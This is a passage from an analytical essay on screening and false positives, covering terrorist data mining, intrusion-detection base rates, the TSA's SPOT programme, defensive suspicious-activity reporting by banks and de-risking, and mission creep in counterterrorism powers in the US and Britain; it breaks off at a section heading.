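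The National Research Council committee was less pessimistic about this. It thought some patterns would be hard to hide, and an agency using many methods might catch what any one of them missed. That is plausible when an attack requires something unusual, such as a toxin or a large quantity of explosives, because the attacker has to get it. It is much less plausible for a shooting, which needs only a gun from a shop. The committee expected data mining to be most useful against attacks of intermediate size, such as truck bombs. The planners of a nuclear attack would have more preparations to hide, but would probably also be better at hiding them.

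These reports predate large language models, which can assess a file without thousands of labelled examples. The shortage of past cases is therefore a weaker objection to building a screening system than it was in 2009, but it is still a strong objection to trusting one, because measuring the detection rate requires testing the system on real plotters.

### A cheap second look

Defenders of screening can reply that these objections are to using it to decide who is a terrorist, which nobody should propose. A screening program can instead rank people from most to least suspicious, and analysts can then take a quick look at the top of the list. The National Research Council committee points out that most data-mining methods do produce a ranking, and that people decide where to draw the line. A program that was bad at recognising terrorists but good at recognising harmless people could still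 save investigators a lot of work. JASON accepted that a false alarm every month might be reasonable if it only activated better tools, though those tools would need measured error rates of their own.

The strength of this reply depends first on how long each case takes to investigate. If an analyst could settle each of the 303,000 cases in an hour, about 170 people could finish the list in a year and find nearly 3,000 plotters, which would be well worth the effort. If each case took 100 hours, the list would take more than four years for the 3,700 people the FBI planned to have working on counterterrorism in 2002. During that time they would not be pursuing better leads, which was one of Jonas and Harper's main worries.

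The follow-up check must also be able to show whether the alarm was false. Opening a bag does, but a quick look at a person's file usually doesn't, because a careful plotter who has not yet bought anything may have a file that looks like his neighbour's. The analyst must then either close the case and perhaps miss him, or keep it open and spend more time on it. The human check also adds nothing if analysts accept whatever result the computer gives, and the committee warned that inexperienced ones may do this to play safe.

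Finally, the ranking has to put real plotters near the top. German police tried staged screening after the 2001 attacks. They searched official and university registers for men who resembled the hijackers: aged 18 to 40, Muslim, current or former students, legally resident, and from one of 26 countries. They found about 32,000 matches, compared them with a list of some 4 million people with relevant skills or access, such as pilots and nuclear plant employees, and were left with 1,689 names.

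The police investigated these men at greater length and after a year had found no terrorist "sleepers". They did arrest seven suspected members of a terrorist cell in Hamburg, but none of the seven fitted the profile. The exercise had used data on about 8.3 million people, and in 2006 Germany's constitutional court ruled it unconstitutional. Screening in stages reduced millions of people to a number the police could investigate, as intended, but it failed because the profile described the previous attackers.

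A list made in the United States looks much more successful. Soon after the attacks Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched its records for people whose religion, ethnicity and other characteristics suggested to him a link to terrorism. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper seem too harsh in treating this as a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. A name on the list was about 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker's as one chosen at random from the population, and the police could certainly have checked 1,200 people. Their much stronger objection is that Asher made the list when everyone already knew what kind of people had carried out the attacks. The Germans used similar knowledge to look for future attackers and found none.

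Jonas and Harper would rather start from a known suspect and trace his connections. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for two al-Qaeda associates, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack one of the planes on September 11. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. Several of the other hijackers shared homes, credit cards or contact numbers with one another. Jonas and Harper admit this is easy to say in hindsight, but think a determined search might have exposed enough of the group to disrupt the plot.

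Such searches work better because precision rises with the share of plotters among the people tested. If one in 20 of a plotter's close associates is also a plotter, the imaginary test from the start has a precision of 98% among them, with the same error rates. The National Research Council committee also considered this kind of search clearly useful. But it has to start from a known person, so it offers little against someone who plans an attack alone and has never come to anyone's attention.

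### Alarms on a computer network

Cyber defenders had faced the same problem earlier. An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Axelsson calculated how accurate such a system would have to be.

He imagined a small office with a few dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that detects every intrusion has a precision of 66%, and one that detects 70% of them has a precision of 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets around 100 false alarms a day, so even a system that detects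 both intrusions has a precision of only about 2%.

One person might just manage to investigate 100 alarms, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing it. No experiments had yet tested this with intrusion alarms, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars can exploit this distrust, and Axelsson cited advice from as early as 1948 that the best time to attack a building is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. If guards ignore alarms, false positives lead to false negatives, because nobody responds when the system detects a real intruder.

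Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests. Some systems looked for signatures of known attacks, and the best of these came close to 1 false alarm in 100,000 events, though in one large test their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. Other systems flagged any unusual behaviour, which should help detect new attacks, but those he had results for had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The tests were few and partly artificial, and he left open whether better systems could meet his requirement.

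Later research found that alert overload persisted in these systems, and that it was not uncommon for 99% of their alerts to be false alarms. In Axelsson's office, that would mean about 200 alarms a day for two intrusions. Cyber defenders face real attacks all the time, so they get regular practice and can adjust their systems to what they find. An agency looking for a nuclear plot may get just as many false alarms without ever getting a true one.

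### Watching passengers for signs of fear

The best-documented attempt to screen people for hostile intentions is Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), an American airport programme that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing in 2003. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent some $900 million on the programme since 2007. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

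SPOT screened passengers in stages. Officers watched each passenger for less than 30 seconds and gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They talked to and searched passengers who had enough points, which took 13 minutes on average. If a passenger gained more points, or the officers found something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

At the 49 airports that GAO analysed, officers stopped about 61,000 passengers in two years and referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those stopped. The TSA's database recorded the grounds for arrest as forged documents, illegal presence in the country, outstanding warrants, drugs, undeclared currency or "other". Officials said they had passed on 50 to 60 cases for further investigation of possible links to terrorism, but rarely if ever learned the outcome.

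GAO also examined four reviews, covering more than 400 studies, which found that people who judge by behaviour can tell lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose an officer is right 54% of the time about plotters and harmless passengers alike, and one passenger in 100,000 is a plotter. Among the passengers the officer flags, still only about one in 85,000 would be a plotter. Much of this research concerns lying rather than fear of being caught with a bomb, so it doesn't prove that SPOT could not work. But GAO found little research on detecting hostile intent, and none that supported the programme.

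A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, for example one with a forged document. GAO found serious faults in the comparison. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. The random passengers also started with few or no points but needed the same total before officers called the police, so they were less likely to meet a policeman who could arrest them. At one airport, officers picked the random passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding and accused it of using different statistical methods that led to misleading conclusions. GAO replied that it had repeated the original analysis with the same methods and got essentially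 the same results, so the dispute was about the data.

Officers did not apply the signs consistently either. Some stopped nobody in a month's work while others stopped as many as 26 people, and at least 76 officers were involved in no referrals in two years. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

SPOT had false negatives as well. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, GAO's 2010 review found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through airports with the programme at least 23 times, and officers caught none of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a plotter who isn't carrying out an attack that day has less reason to look afraid. GAO (2011) repeated the sensible suggestion to study airport video of such people, which might reveal behaviour that terrorists share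 or show that they generally behave like everyone else.

The TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened its list of signs to 36. It cited 178 sources to support these signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar material. After running the programme for more than a decade, the agency was still looking for evidence that it could work. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, Kristi Noem, as Secretary of Homeland Security, later ended a related programme, Quiet Skies, in which undercover air marshals watched passengers' behaviour.

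### What a false positive costs

Most passengers whom SPOT wrongly flagged lost very little. At 13 minutes each, the 61,000 stops took about 13,000 hours of passengers' time over two years. Some passengers lost more than 13 minutes, and being searched by officers who suspect you is unpleasant, especially if you think they chose you for your race. Still, the main loss was the roughly $200 million spent each year, which could have paid for security measures with better evidence behind them.

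The harm done by a given false positive rate therefore depends on what happens to the people it affects. If each of the 300,000 harmless people from the imaginary test has a 13-minute search, they lose about seven years between them. If the police use the same test, with the same precision, but detain each of them for two weeks, they lose 11,500 years, and many lose their jobs and reputations too.

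The harsher the response, the more precise the test has to be. At a precision of 1%, a response harms about 100 harmless people for each plotter it reaches, so reaching one plotter must be worth more than the harm to those 100. A bag search easily meets this standard if it has a good chance of finding a plotter's bomb. Detention might meet it too if each plotter were likely to kill thousands, but few are, and this calculation leaves out what the state owes to people who have done nothing. Dershowitz asked whether it is really better for ten potential mass terrorists to go free than for one innocent suspect to be detained. A government that detained everyone this test flagged would lock up about a thousand innocent people for every ten plotters.

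If the government repeated the test every year and its errors were random, it would flag about 3 million different harmless people over ten years, almost all of them only once. If the errors came from something permanent, such as a name that resembles a terrorist's, it would flag the same 300,000 people every year. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases, but ten yearly searches burden one person much more than a single search burdens each of ten people.

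False alarms can be costly even when nobody is accused. JASON reports that Chinese authorities predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s but gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake that killed about a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s China had more than thirty widely publicised earthquake warnings, none of which proved accurate. The evacuations and lost business were so expensive that the government demanded better scientific evidence for predictions and introduced penalties for wrong ones. Such penalties reduce false alarms but also give unsure forecasters a reason to keep quiet. American banks have the opposite incentive, because they risk punishment for failing to report a suspicious payment and almost none for reporting a harmless one.

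## Over-reporting by institutions that fear blame

Defensive reporting means reporting doubtful cases to avoid blame, whether or not the reports are useful. For example, a bank risks a fine only for the payments it fails to report, so it has good reason to report any payment it is unsure about and leave investigators to assess it.

The same incentive exists outside banking. A manufacturer may be sued for leaving a danger off a label, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary warning, so manufacturers add warnings until customers stop reading them. AI companies face a similar incentive when they decide which users to report to the police.

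### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models the problem as a game between a bank and a government. The bank can spend money checking a payment for a hint of whether it is money laundering, then decide whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong its suspicion was, because a short form doesn't convey everything the bank knows about a customer. The government investigates some payments harder than others, and fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

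Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are laundering. It checks every payment, and the check is right 90% of the time, so the bank marks 900 of the laundered payments as suspicious, along with 9,900 honest ones. If it reports only these 10,800 payments, one report in 12 involves laundering, compared with one in 892 of the payments it doesn't report.

In the model, the government concentrates on the payments most likely to be criminal. If it discovers the truth about 37% of the reported payments and 0.5% of the others, it catches about 330 of the 1,000 laundered payments.

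A payment that the bank has checked and found unsuspicious still has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering. If it is, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the government would find out, so the chance of a fine is about 1 in 178,000. If filing a report costs $100, the bank saves money by reporting this payment only if the fine is more than $17.8 million. Above that level, it reports every payment. If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't check its payments at all, because paying an occasional fine is cheaper.

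| Fine for a missed payment | What the bank does | Laundered payments caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Checks and reports nothing | 45 |
| $5 million | Checks everything, reports 10,800 payments | 330 |
| $20 million | Checks everything, reports all 100,000 payments | 45 |

When the bank reports every payment, the government learns nothing from a report. It has to spread its effort evenly and catches no more launderers than it would without reports. The bank has still spent $11 million on checks and paperwork, so society would be better off with no fines.

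Real banks report only a small share of their payments, so they are far from this extreme. But higher fines still give them reason to report weaker suspicions, which makes the average report less informative.

Takáts also concluded that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Suppose that after a terrorist attack the government steps up its efforts, doubling its chance of discovering a laundered payment that the bank didn't report to 1 in 100. Any fine above $8.9 million now makes the bank report everything, so a $12 million fine that worked well before the attack backfires. Takáts therefore considers the higher fines in the Patriot Act an understandable mistake.

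One remedy is to lower the fines. Another is to charge banks for each report, because every report makes the others harder to use and the bank that files it doesn't bear that burden. In the example, a charge of $400 would raise the cost of a report to $500 and the limit on useful fines from $17.8 million to $89 million. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole. But the charge would also make it more expensive to do the job properly, so the lowest fine that gets the bank to check its payments would rise from about $460,000 to $1.4 million. A government that doesn't know a bank's costs could easily set the charge too high and discourage good reports.

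### Testing the model

American figures from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

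This evidence is suggestive but weak. The number of prosecutions also depends on how many people investigate laundering, and in 2002 the FBI planned to take hundreds of agents off drug and white-collar cases. That can't explain why the decline began earlier, but it may explain some of the later decline. The American figures also don't measure the quality of the reports.

Italy has better data because its financial intelligence unit rates every report from 0 (no risk) to 5 (maximum risk). *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses these ratings to study 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which inspectors visited 325. It estimates that an inspection increased a bank's reports by about 18% compared with similar banks. The increase came mainly after inspections that led to disciplinary action. It included both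 high-risk and low-risk reports, so the banks were not just filing needless reports. All four researchers worked for the central bank or its intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections, so they were assessing their own employer.

Even if the estimate is right, it is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting only up to a limit. Many Italian banks may have been well below theirs. The median bank in the sample filed two reports a quarter.

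Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, which studied Italy between 2009 and 2012, just after the country began asking banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They found that false positives had probably increased and false negatives had fallen, though they had to infer the fall from a theoretical model because nobody can count undetected launderers.

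Both Italian papers cite an earlier comparison of the Netherlands and the United States, which had made similar reforms. Reports improved in the Netherlands, where supervisors preferred to educate banks, but only became more numerous in the United States, where supervisors preferred harsh penalties. Two countries are too few to show that the supervisors' approach caused the difference, but banks plausibly learn more about what investigators need by talking with supervisors than by being fined.

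### From alert to report

A cash report requires no judgement, because the $10,000 threshold determines whether a bank must file one. A SAR usually begins with an alert from software that monitors payments. A simple rule might flag several cash deposits just below $10,000, which can mean someone is splitting up money to avoid a cash report. Newer systems look for patterns across many accounts. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) points out that these systems can flag a payment that would look ordinary by itself.

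An analyst at the bank then examines the alert and either closes it or writes a report. Most alerts will be false because real threats are rare, but closing one is riskier for the analyst than reporting it. When Italian inspectors find a suspicious payment that a bank didn't report, they ask the bank why, and managers and employees can be penalized as well as the bank. Nobody asks the analyst to explain a needless report, which takes between half an hour and three hours to complete, according to a FinCEN estimate that Takáts cites.

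The law also leaves the word "suspicious" vague. Takáts explains that this is deliberate, because launderers could plan around a precise definition, but it leaves honest analysts unsure what to report. They may have too many alerts to examine each one closely, and they may not understand why the software raised a particular one. Pavlidis and colleagues argue that people in this position tend to defer to the computer.

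Takáts expected technology to make over-reporting worse by making reports cheaper to file. If software that drafts reports cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the limit on useful fines in the example would fall from $17.8 million to $1.8 million. The time an analyst needs to write a report is one of the few things that discourage pointless reports.

### How investigators use the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), up from 4.3 million SARs three years earlier. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN.

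The tax authority's criminal investigators provide the clearest evidence of how useful these reports are. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report, though 88.6% had at least one report about the main suspect on file.

The FBI publishes the share of its active investigations that are linked to a SAR or cash report, though a link doesn't mean the report came first. The share is 47.6% in its organised drug crime programme, 38.8% in complex financial crime and 15.1% in international terrorism, the lowest of the five programmes listed. The terrorism programme's subjects appeared in 636 SARs during the year, about one in every 7,500 that FinCEN received.

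Terrorism is a difficult target for a system built to find large criminal profits. Takáts notes that the 11 September attacks required transfers of only $0.5 million, while launderers moved $7 billion of Russian money through the Bank of New York in the 1990s.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Banks are required to file these reports, so defensive reporting can't explain why so few are viewed. Inflation is a more likely cause. The Treasury has not raised the $10,000 reporting threshold since setting it in 1972, although the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports filed each year since 2014 by at least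 90%.

A report that nobody has opened may still be useful later if its subject becomes a suspect. Raising the reporting threshold would also let launderers deposit more cash at a time without attracting attention. GAO therefore recommended that FinCEN first study which kinds of report investigators rarely open. FinCEN agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

The results of the reports are even harder to determine. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the government has no complete figures on the outcomes of illicit-finance investigations, such as convictions and confiscated money, because each agency keeps its own records. A Justice Department task force was building a shared database, but the department closed the task force in 2025 and divided its work among other bodies.

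FinCEN also surveys the people who search its data. Of about 1,400 who responded in fiscal 2025, 91% found the information valuable and 86% said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. But people who find the data useful may be more likely to answer. GAO found response rates of 2 to 10% for the 2018 to 2022 surveys, and FinCEN concedes that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the latest results.

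### The dispute over 275 investigations

Critics of the system think its figures are damning. The Cato Institute's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) argues that banks and other businesses filed 28.7 million reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and that these started only about 275 criminal investigations.

The figure of 275 is too low even on Anthony's own assumptions. The tax authority had not yet published its 2025 count of investigations, so Anthony estimated it at 2,631 from earlier years. Multiplying this by 11.7% gives about 308 investigations that began with a report. To get 275, one has to multiply again by 89.3%, the share of those 308 that began with a SAR. The figure therefore leaves out investigations that began with cash reports or other kinds of report, but Anthony compares it with the total for all reports.

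The correction makes little difference to the argument. A more serious problem is that both numbers cover only one agency. FinCEN doesn't publish how many FBI investigations began with a report, and this year it left out figures for Homeland Security. Anthony also calculates a more generous rate by assuming that reports led to all 5,957 arrests the FBI linked to them, but it is still only one arrest for every 4,800 reports.

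On a comparable basis, there was one tax-crime investigation for about every 17,500 suspicious activity reports and one for about every 760,000 cash reports. Anthony adds that the share of the tax authority's investigations that begin with a report has fallen four years in a row. Takáts's model would predict a fall as reports multiply, but the share would also fall if investigators found more cases in other ways.

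Anthony's main objection is constitutional. If reports are mostly useful once the police have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for that person's bank records, and banks wouldn't have to report millions of other customers. Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act already helps investigators who don't know which bank to ask, a problem that supporters of reporting could raise. It lets investigators send banks the names of people they suspect, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 matches. This procedure resembles the suspect-first searches that Jonas and Harper recommended.

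Such requests can't reveal a criminal whom nobody suspects yet. The best argument for mass reporting is therefore the investigations that began with a report, around 308 a year at the tax authority and an unknown number elsewhere. A few hundred cases could justify a very expensive system if they included major drug cartels, but not if they were mostly small frauds. Without figures on outcomes, neither side can show which is closer to the truth.

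The cost is also uncertain. Anthony cites an estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance, nearly 200 times FinCEN's budget of $300 million. The estimate comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in the subject. Even at three hours each and $100 an hour, writing 4.8 million SARs would cost only about $1.4 billion. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the money must go to other work, such as checking customers and investigating alerts that turn out to be false.

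### Closing accounts to avoid the risk

A bank can also avoid blame by refusing to serve the customers most likely to cause trouble. In a practice called de-risking, banks drop whole groups of customers because checking each one costs too much.

Suppose a bank's customers include 200 remittance companies, which send migrants' money to their families abroad. The bank earns $20,000 a year from each company, but checking each one properly would cost $30,000 a year, so it would lose $10,000 a year on every company it checked. If it skipped the checks, a single dishonest company might lead to a fine of millions. The safest choice for the bank is to close all 200 accounts, even if 199 of the companies are honest.

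Remittance companies are particularly vulnerable because they handle many small payments, often to countries where banks struggle to verify anything. In 2013 Barclays told many of them that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, which had hardly any banks and where many families depended on relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure.

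Regulators can add to the burden on such companies. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, FinCEN renewed an order in September 2026 that requires money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, a tenth of the usual threshold. However, FinCEN narrowed the areas in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular postcodes, so fewer businesses now have to comply.

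Charities that work in war zones pose a similar problem for banks, because a terrorist group may collect money in the name of relief. In 2014 HSBC told several Muslim organisations in Britain, including an aid charity called the Ummah Welfare Trust, that they had fallen outside its "risk appetite". A bank can make such a decision without accusing anyone of a crime, so the charity has no accusation to disprove.

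These cases show that de-risking happens, but not how common it is or how much of it is due to fear of fines. Banks also close accounts that earn them too little. For small remittance companies, the two reasons are hard to separate because the cost of the checks helps make the accounts unprofitable.

The harm falls on several groups. Banks pay for compliance and can pass some of the expense on to customers. Honest businesses and charities lose accounts, and migrants may have to pay more to send money home. Some customers will turn to informal transfer networks, which Takáts notes usually leave no proper paper trail, so investigators may see less than before. The government doesn't pay banks for the reports, so it has little reason to ask for fewer.

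Customers may also not know why a bank has dropped them, because banks cannot legally reveal that they have filed a SAR. In September 2026 American regulators clarified that banks may tell customers that a closure could be related to suspected fraud and discuss the underlying payments, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists.

### The 2026 proposal

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness instead of their technical compliance. Banks could move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up a programme, regulators could take certain actions over how it ran the programme only for the most serious deficiencies. They would have to consult FinCEN first.

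In Takáts's terms, this would work like a lower fine. An analyst who closed an alert in good faith would have less to fear if the customer later turned out to be a launderer. The bank would therefore have less reason to over-report, but it would still pay nothing for a useless report, so it would have no new reason to be selective. It is also unclear how examiners would recognise an effective programme when the government doesn't collect complete figures on results. They might instead check whether the bank's procedures look sensible, which is close to what they are supposed to stop doing.

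Banks will also watch the penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion of them in fiscal 2025, compared with $35 million for reporting failures in 2004. *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026) reports that the bank was fined that amount in October 2026. Large fines needn't cause defensive reporting if they punish only deliberate wrongdoing, which Morrison Foerster describes as the current focus of enforcement. But compliance officers have to believe that regulators will treat honest mistakes differently, and the proposal may help convince them only after banks have seen regulators overlook a few such mistakes.

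A narrower proposal from November 2026 would change the checks on business owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that banks would no longer have to collect the same information each time a business opened another account. But the proposal confirms that banks may ask about owners' immigration status, a new purpose for financial data. It would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number, which could make it harder for some immigrants to open a business account.

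The April proposal is FinCEN's third attempt at this reform, after it asked for comments on similar ideas in 2020 and proposed a rule in 2024 (FinCEN, 2026). Comments on the new version closed on 9 June 2026, and in July the Federal Reserve proposed matching changes for the banks it supervises. FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December, so the existing requirements still apply.

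## Mission creep

Mission creep means using a power for purposes other than countering the threat that justified granting it. A city does this if it puts up cameras to spot car bombs and later uses them to fine people for littering. The fines may be lawful and even popular, but the city council never asked whether catching litterers was worth filming everybody.

Critics often use "mission creep" to describe unlawful abuse or a legislature's open extension of a power, but both differ from it in important ways. An officer who looks up a former girlfriend in a terrorism database is breaking the rules. Mission creep usually breaks no rule, so stricter enforcement won't stop it. When a legislature votes to add a new purpose to a power, the purpose may be a bad idea, but somebody has had to argue for it in public.

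Uses that the statute always allowed are the hardest to classify. Lawmakers often argue for a bill by pointing to one threat, then pass a text that covers many. Officials may later use the power against another threat the text covers. Whether this is mission creep depends on whether the justification for the power came from the speeches or the text. If the text names several purposes and lawmakers discussed them all, using the power for any of them is not mission creep.

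### Why preventive powers spread

Preventive systems have high fixed costs, but each additional use costs little. Suppose a database of travel records costs $50 million a year to run and each search costs $20. No government would spend $50 million to find stolen vans, but once the database exists, a detective looking for a van has to justify only the $20, and the police budget doesn't include the loss of privacy.

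Legislatures also tend to define the threat loosely. This is reasonable because nobody knows what the next attack will look like, and a narrow definition might leave a gap. But a definition broad enough to cover unforeseen attacks will also cover conduct that few of the law's supporters had in mind.

A rare threat leaves staff and data idle most of the time, while ordinary crime supplies plenty of cases. Screening is also much more precise for common offences. The imaginary test for terrorist plotters described earlier had a precision of 1% when one person in 100,000 was a plotter, but its precision would be 91% for an offence that one person in 100 commits. Officials who want results therefore have good reason to use the system for more common offences. The airport officers who looked for terrorists' behaviour mostly found forged documents, drugs and people without legal status.

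Finally, officials have no measure of success for deciding when to stop. They can credit a preventive power if no attack occurs and ask for more power if one does.

Defenders of wider use can reply that wasting information is worse. If the police already hold a record that would solve a murder, refusing to look at it seems perverse. This is a strong argument for an exception in murder cases, but a much weaker one for minor offences. It also leaves out the effect on future decisions, because a legislature that expects every counterterrorism power to end up in routine policing may refuse to grant one that is needed.

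### Warrants, bank records and cartels

Police who search a house normally have to tell the owner. Section 213 of the Patriot Act allowed federal agents to search first and give notice later, if a judge agreed that immediate notice might, for example, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. In fiscal 2013 federal courts received 11,129 requests for these delayed-notice warrants or for extensions of the delay. Of these, 9,401 concerned drugs and 51 (about 0.5%) concerned terrorism.

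Only 3 of the 763 delayed-notice search warrants in fiscal 2008 involved terrorism, but Section 213 of the Patriot Act covered federal crimes in general from the start. A federal appeals court had approved a delayed-notice search in a cocaine case in 1990, and Congress wrote this existing practice into law in a bill that it passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks and presented as a response to them. Drug searches were therefore always a proper use under the text of the Act, although almost every use has been mission creep if judged by the argument for passing it. The fault lies mainly with how Congress passed the power, since investigators did what the law allowed.

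The Act's section 314(a), which lets investigators ask banks about named suspects, is a much weaker example because it covered money laundering from the start. The title of the part of the Act that contains it also named money laundering before terrorist financing. Only 58 of the 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025, or about 5%, concerned terrorism, but that low share is not enough to show mission creep.

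A government can also change what counts as terrorism. In February 2025 the US State Department designated eight criminal groups, including six Mexican cartels, as foreign terrorist organisations. This made it a terrorism offence to knowingly give them material support, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The government made the change openly but without a vote in Congress.

Supporters of the designations can point out that cartels use bombs and terrorise whole towns. The main objection is that cartels do this for profit. The statute's list of terrorist acts excludes using guns and explosives merely for personal gain, so whether a designation is lawful depends on the cartel's violence having some further aim, such as intimidating a government. Whichever side is right, the designations make terrorism, as officially defined, much less rare. A bank request about cartel money could now count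 as a terrorism request, so the 5% might rise even if investigators do nothing differently.

### A ban on a protest group

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it is meant to influence the government and advance a political cause. In July 2025 the government used this definition to ban Palestine Action, whose members had broken into arms factories and, that June, sprayed paint on two aircraft at an air force base. Before then, ministers had mainly banned groups that kill people.

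A ban also affects people who damage nothing. Membership of a banned group carries up to 14 years in prison, and displaying a sign that suggests support for it is an offence too. In the year to September 2025, police in Great Britain made roughly 1,900 terrorism-related arrests, about 1,600 of them connected with support for Palestine Action. Many of those arrested had sat in a public square holding a placard.

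The ban fits the definition of mission creep well. The case for letting ministers ban such groups rested on the danger of terrorist violence, but this use of the power led to people holding placards making up most of the country's terrorism arrests. The government could say that the statute always allowed the ban, because Parliament included property damage in the definition of terrorism in 2000. That is true of the worst of the group's own actions, but the statute left ministers to decide whether to ban the group.

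In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful. It accepted that a very small number of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, but found that the ban interfered disproportionately with freedom of expression and assembly. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed, so people holding placards in support of the group still risked prosecution.

### Prevent and the Southport attacker

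A broad remit is sometimes justified. Prevent is a British programme meant to stop people from becoming terrorists. Teachers, doctors and others refer people who worry them, the police assess each referral, and a panel of local agencies may offer voluntary support such as mentoring.

In the year to March 2025 Prevent received 8,778 referrals, 27% more than the year before. Officials recorded the type of concern as follows:

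| Type of concern | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No ideology identified | 4,917 | 56% |
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 21% |
| Islamist | 870 | 10% |
| All other types | 1,193 | 14% |

Prevent, a UK counterterrorism programme, seems to have lost its focus, since most referrals involve no identified ideology. William Shawcross, who reviewed it for the government in 2023, made roughly this complaint. He found that staff were referring vulnerable people who posed no terrorism risk to get them other help, such as mental health care. He wanted Prevent to concentrate on ideology again, especially Islamism.

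In July 2024 a 17-year-old, Axel Rudakubana, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Schools had referred him to Prevent three times when he was 13 and 14, the first time for looking up school shootings and the last for reading about a terrorist attack at London Bridge. Each time, officers closed the case without sending it to a panel. A review the government published in February 2025 found that they had closed his case too early and given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology.

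The two reviews seem to conflict. An officer who followed Shawcross's advice strictly would have had a good reason to close Rudakubana's case. But keeping every such case open would affect thousands of people. If one of the 4,917 people referred without an identified ideology were a future killer, the other 4,916 would be false positives, a precision of about 0.02%. Many of the people referred are children, and a referral can leave a police record even if no action follows.

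The low precision would rule out detention, but not a conversation and an offer of help. Some of the false positives may benefit, because a teenager obsessed with massacres probably needs help whether or not he would ever kill anyone. The better objection to the wide remit is that the police run the first stage, and a child who mainly needs a psychiatrist shouldn't have to go through a counterterrorism programme to see one.

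Lord Anderson, Prevent's interim commissioner, recommended in July 2025 that the programme accept people fascinated by mass violence even if they have no ideology. This would not be mission creep if the government were open about the change, because the aim would still be to prevent mass killing, the harm that justified the programme. Defining the remit by that harm would include Rudakubana and still exclude many people whose only problem is poor mental health, but it wouldn't make future killers easier to recognise.

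### Searching for Americans in foreigners' messages

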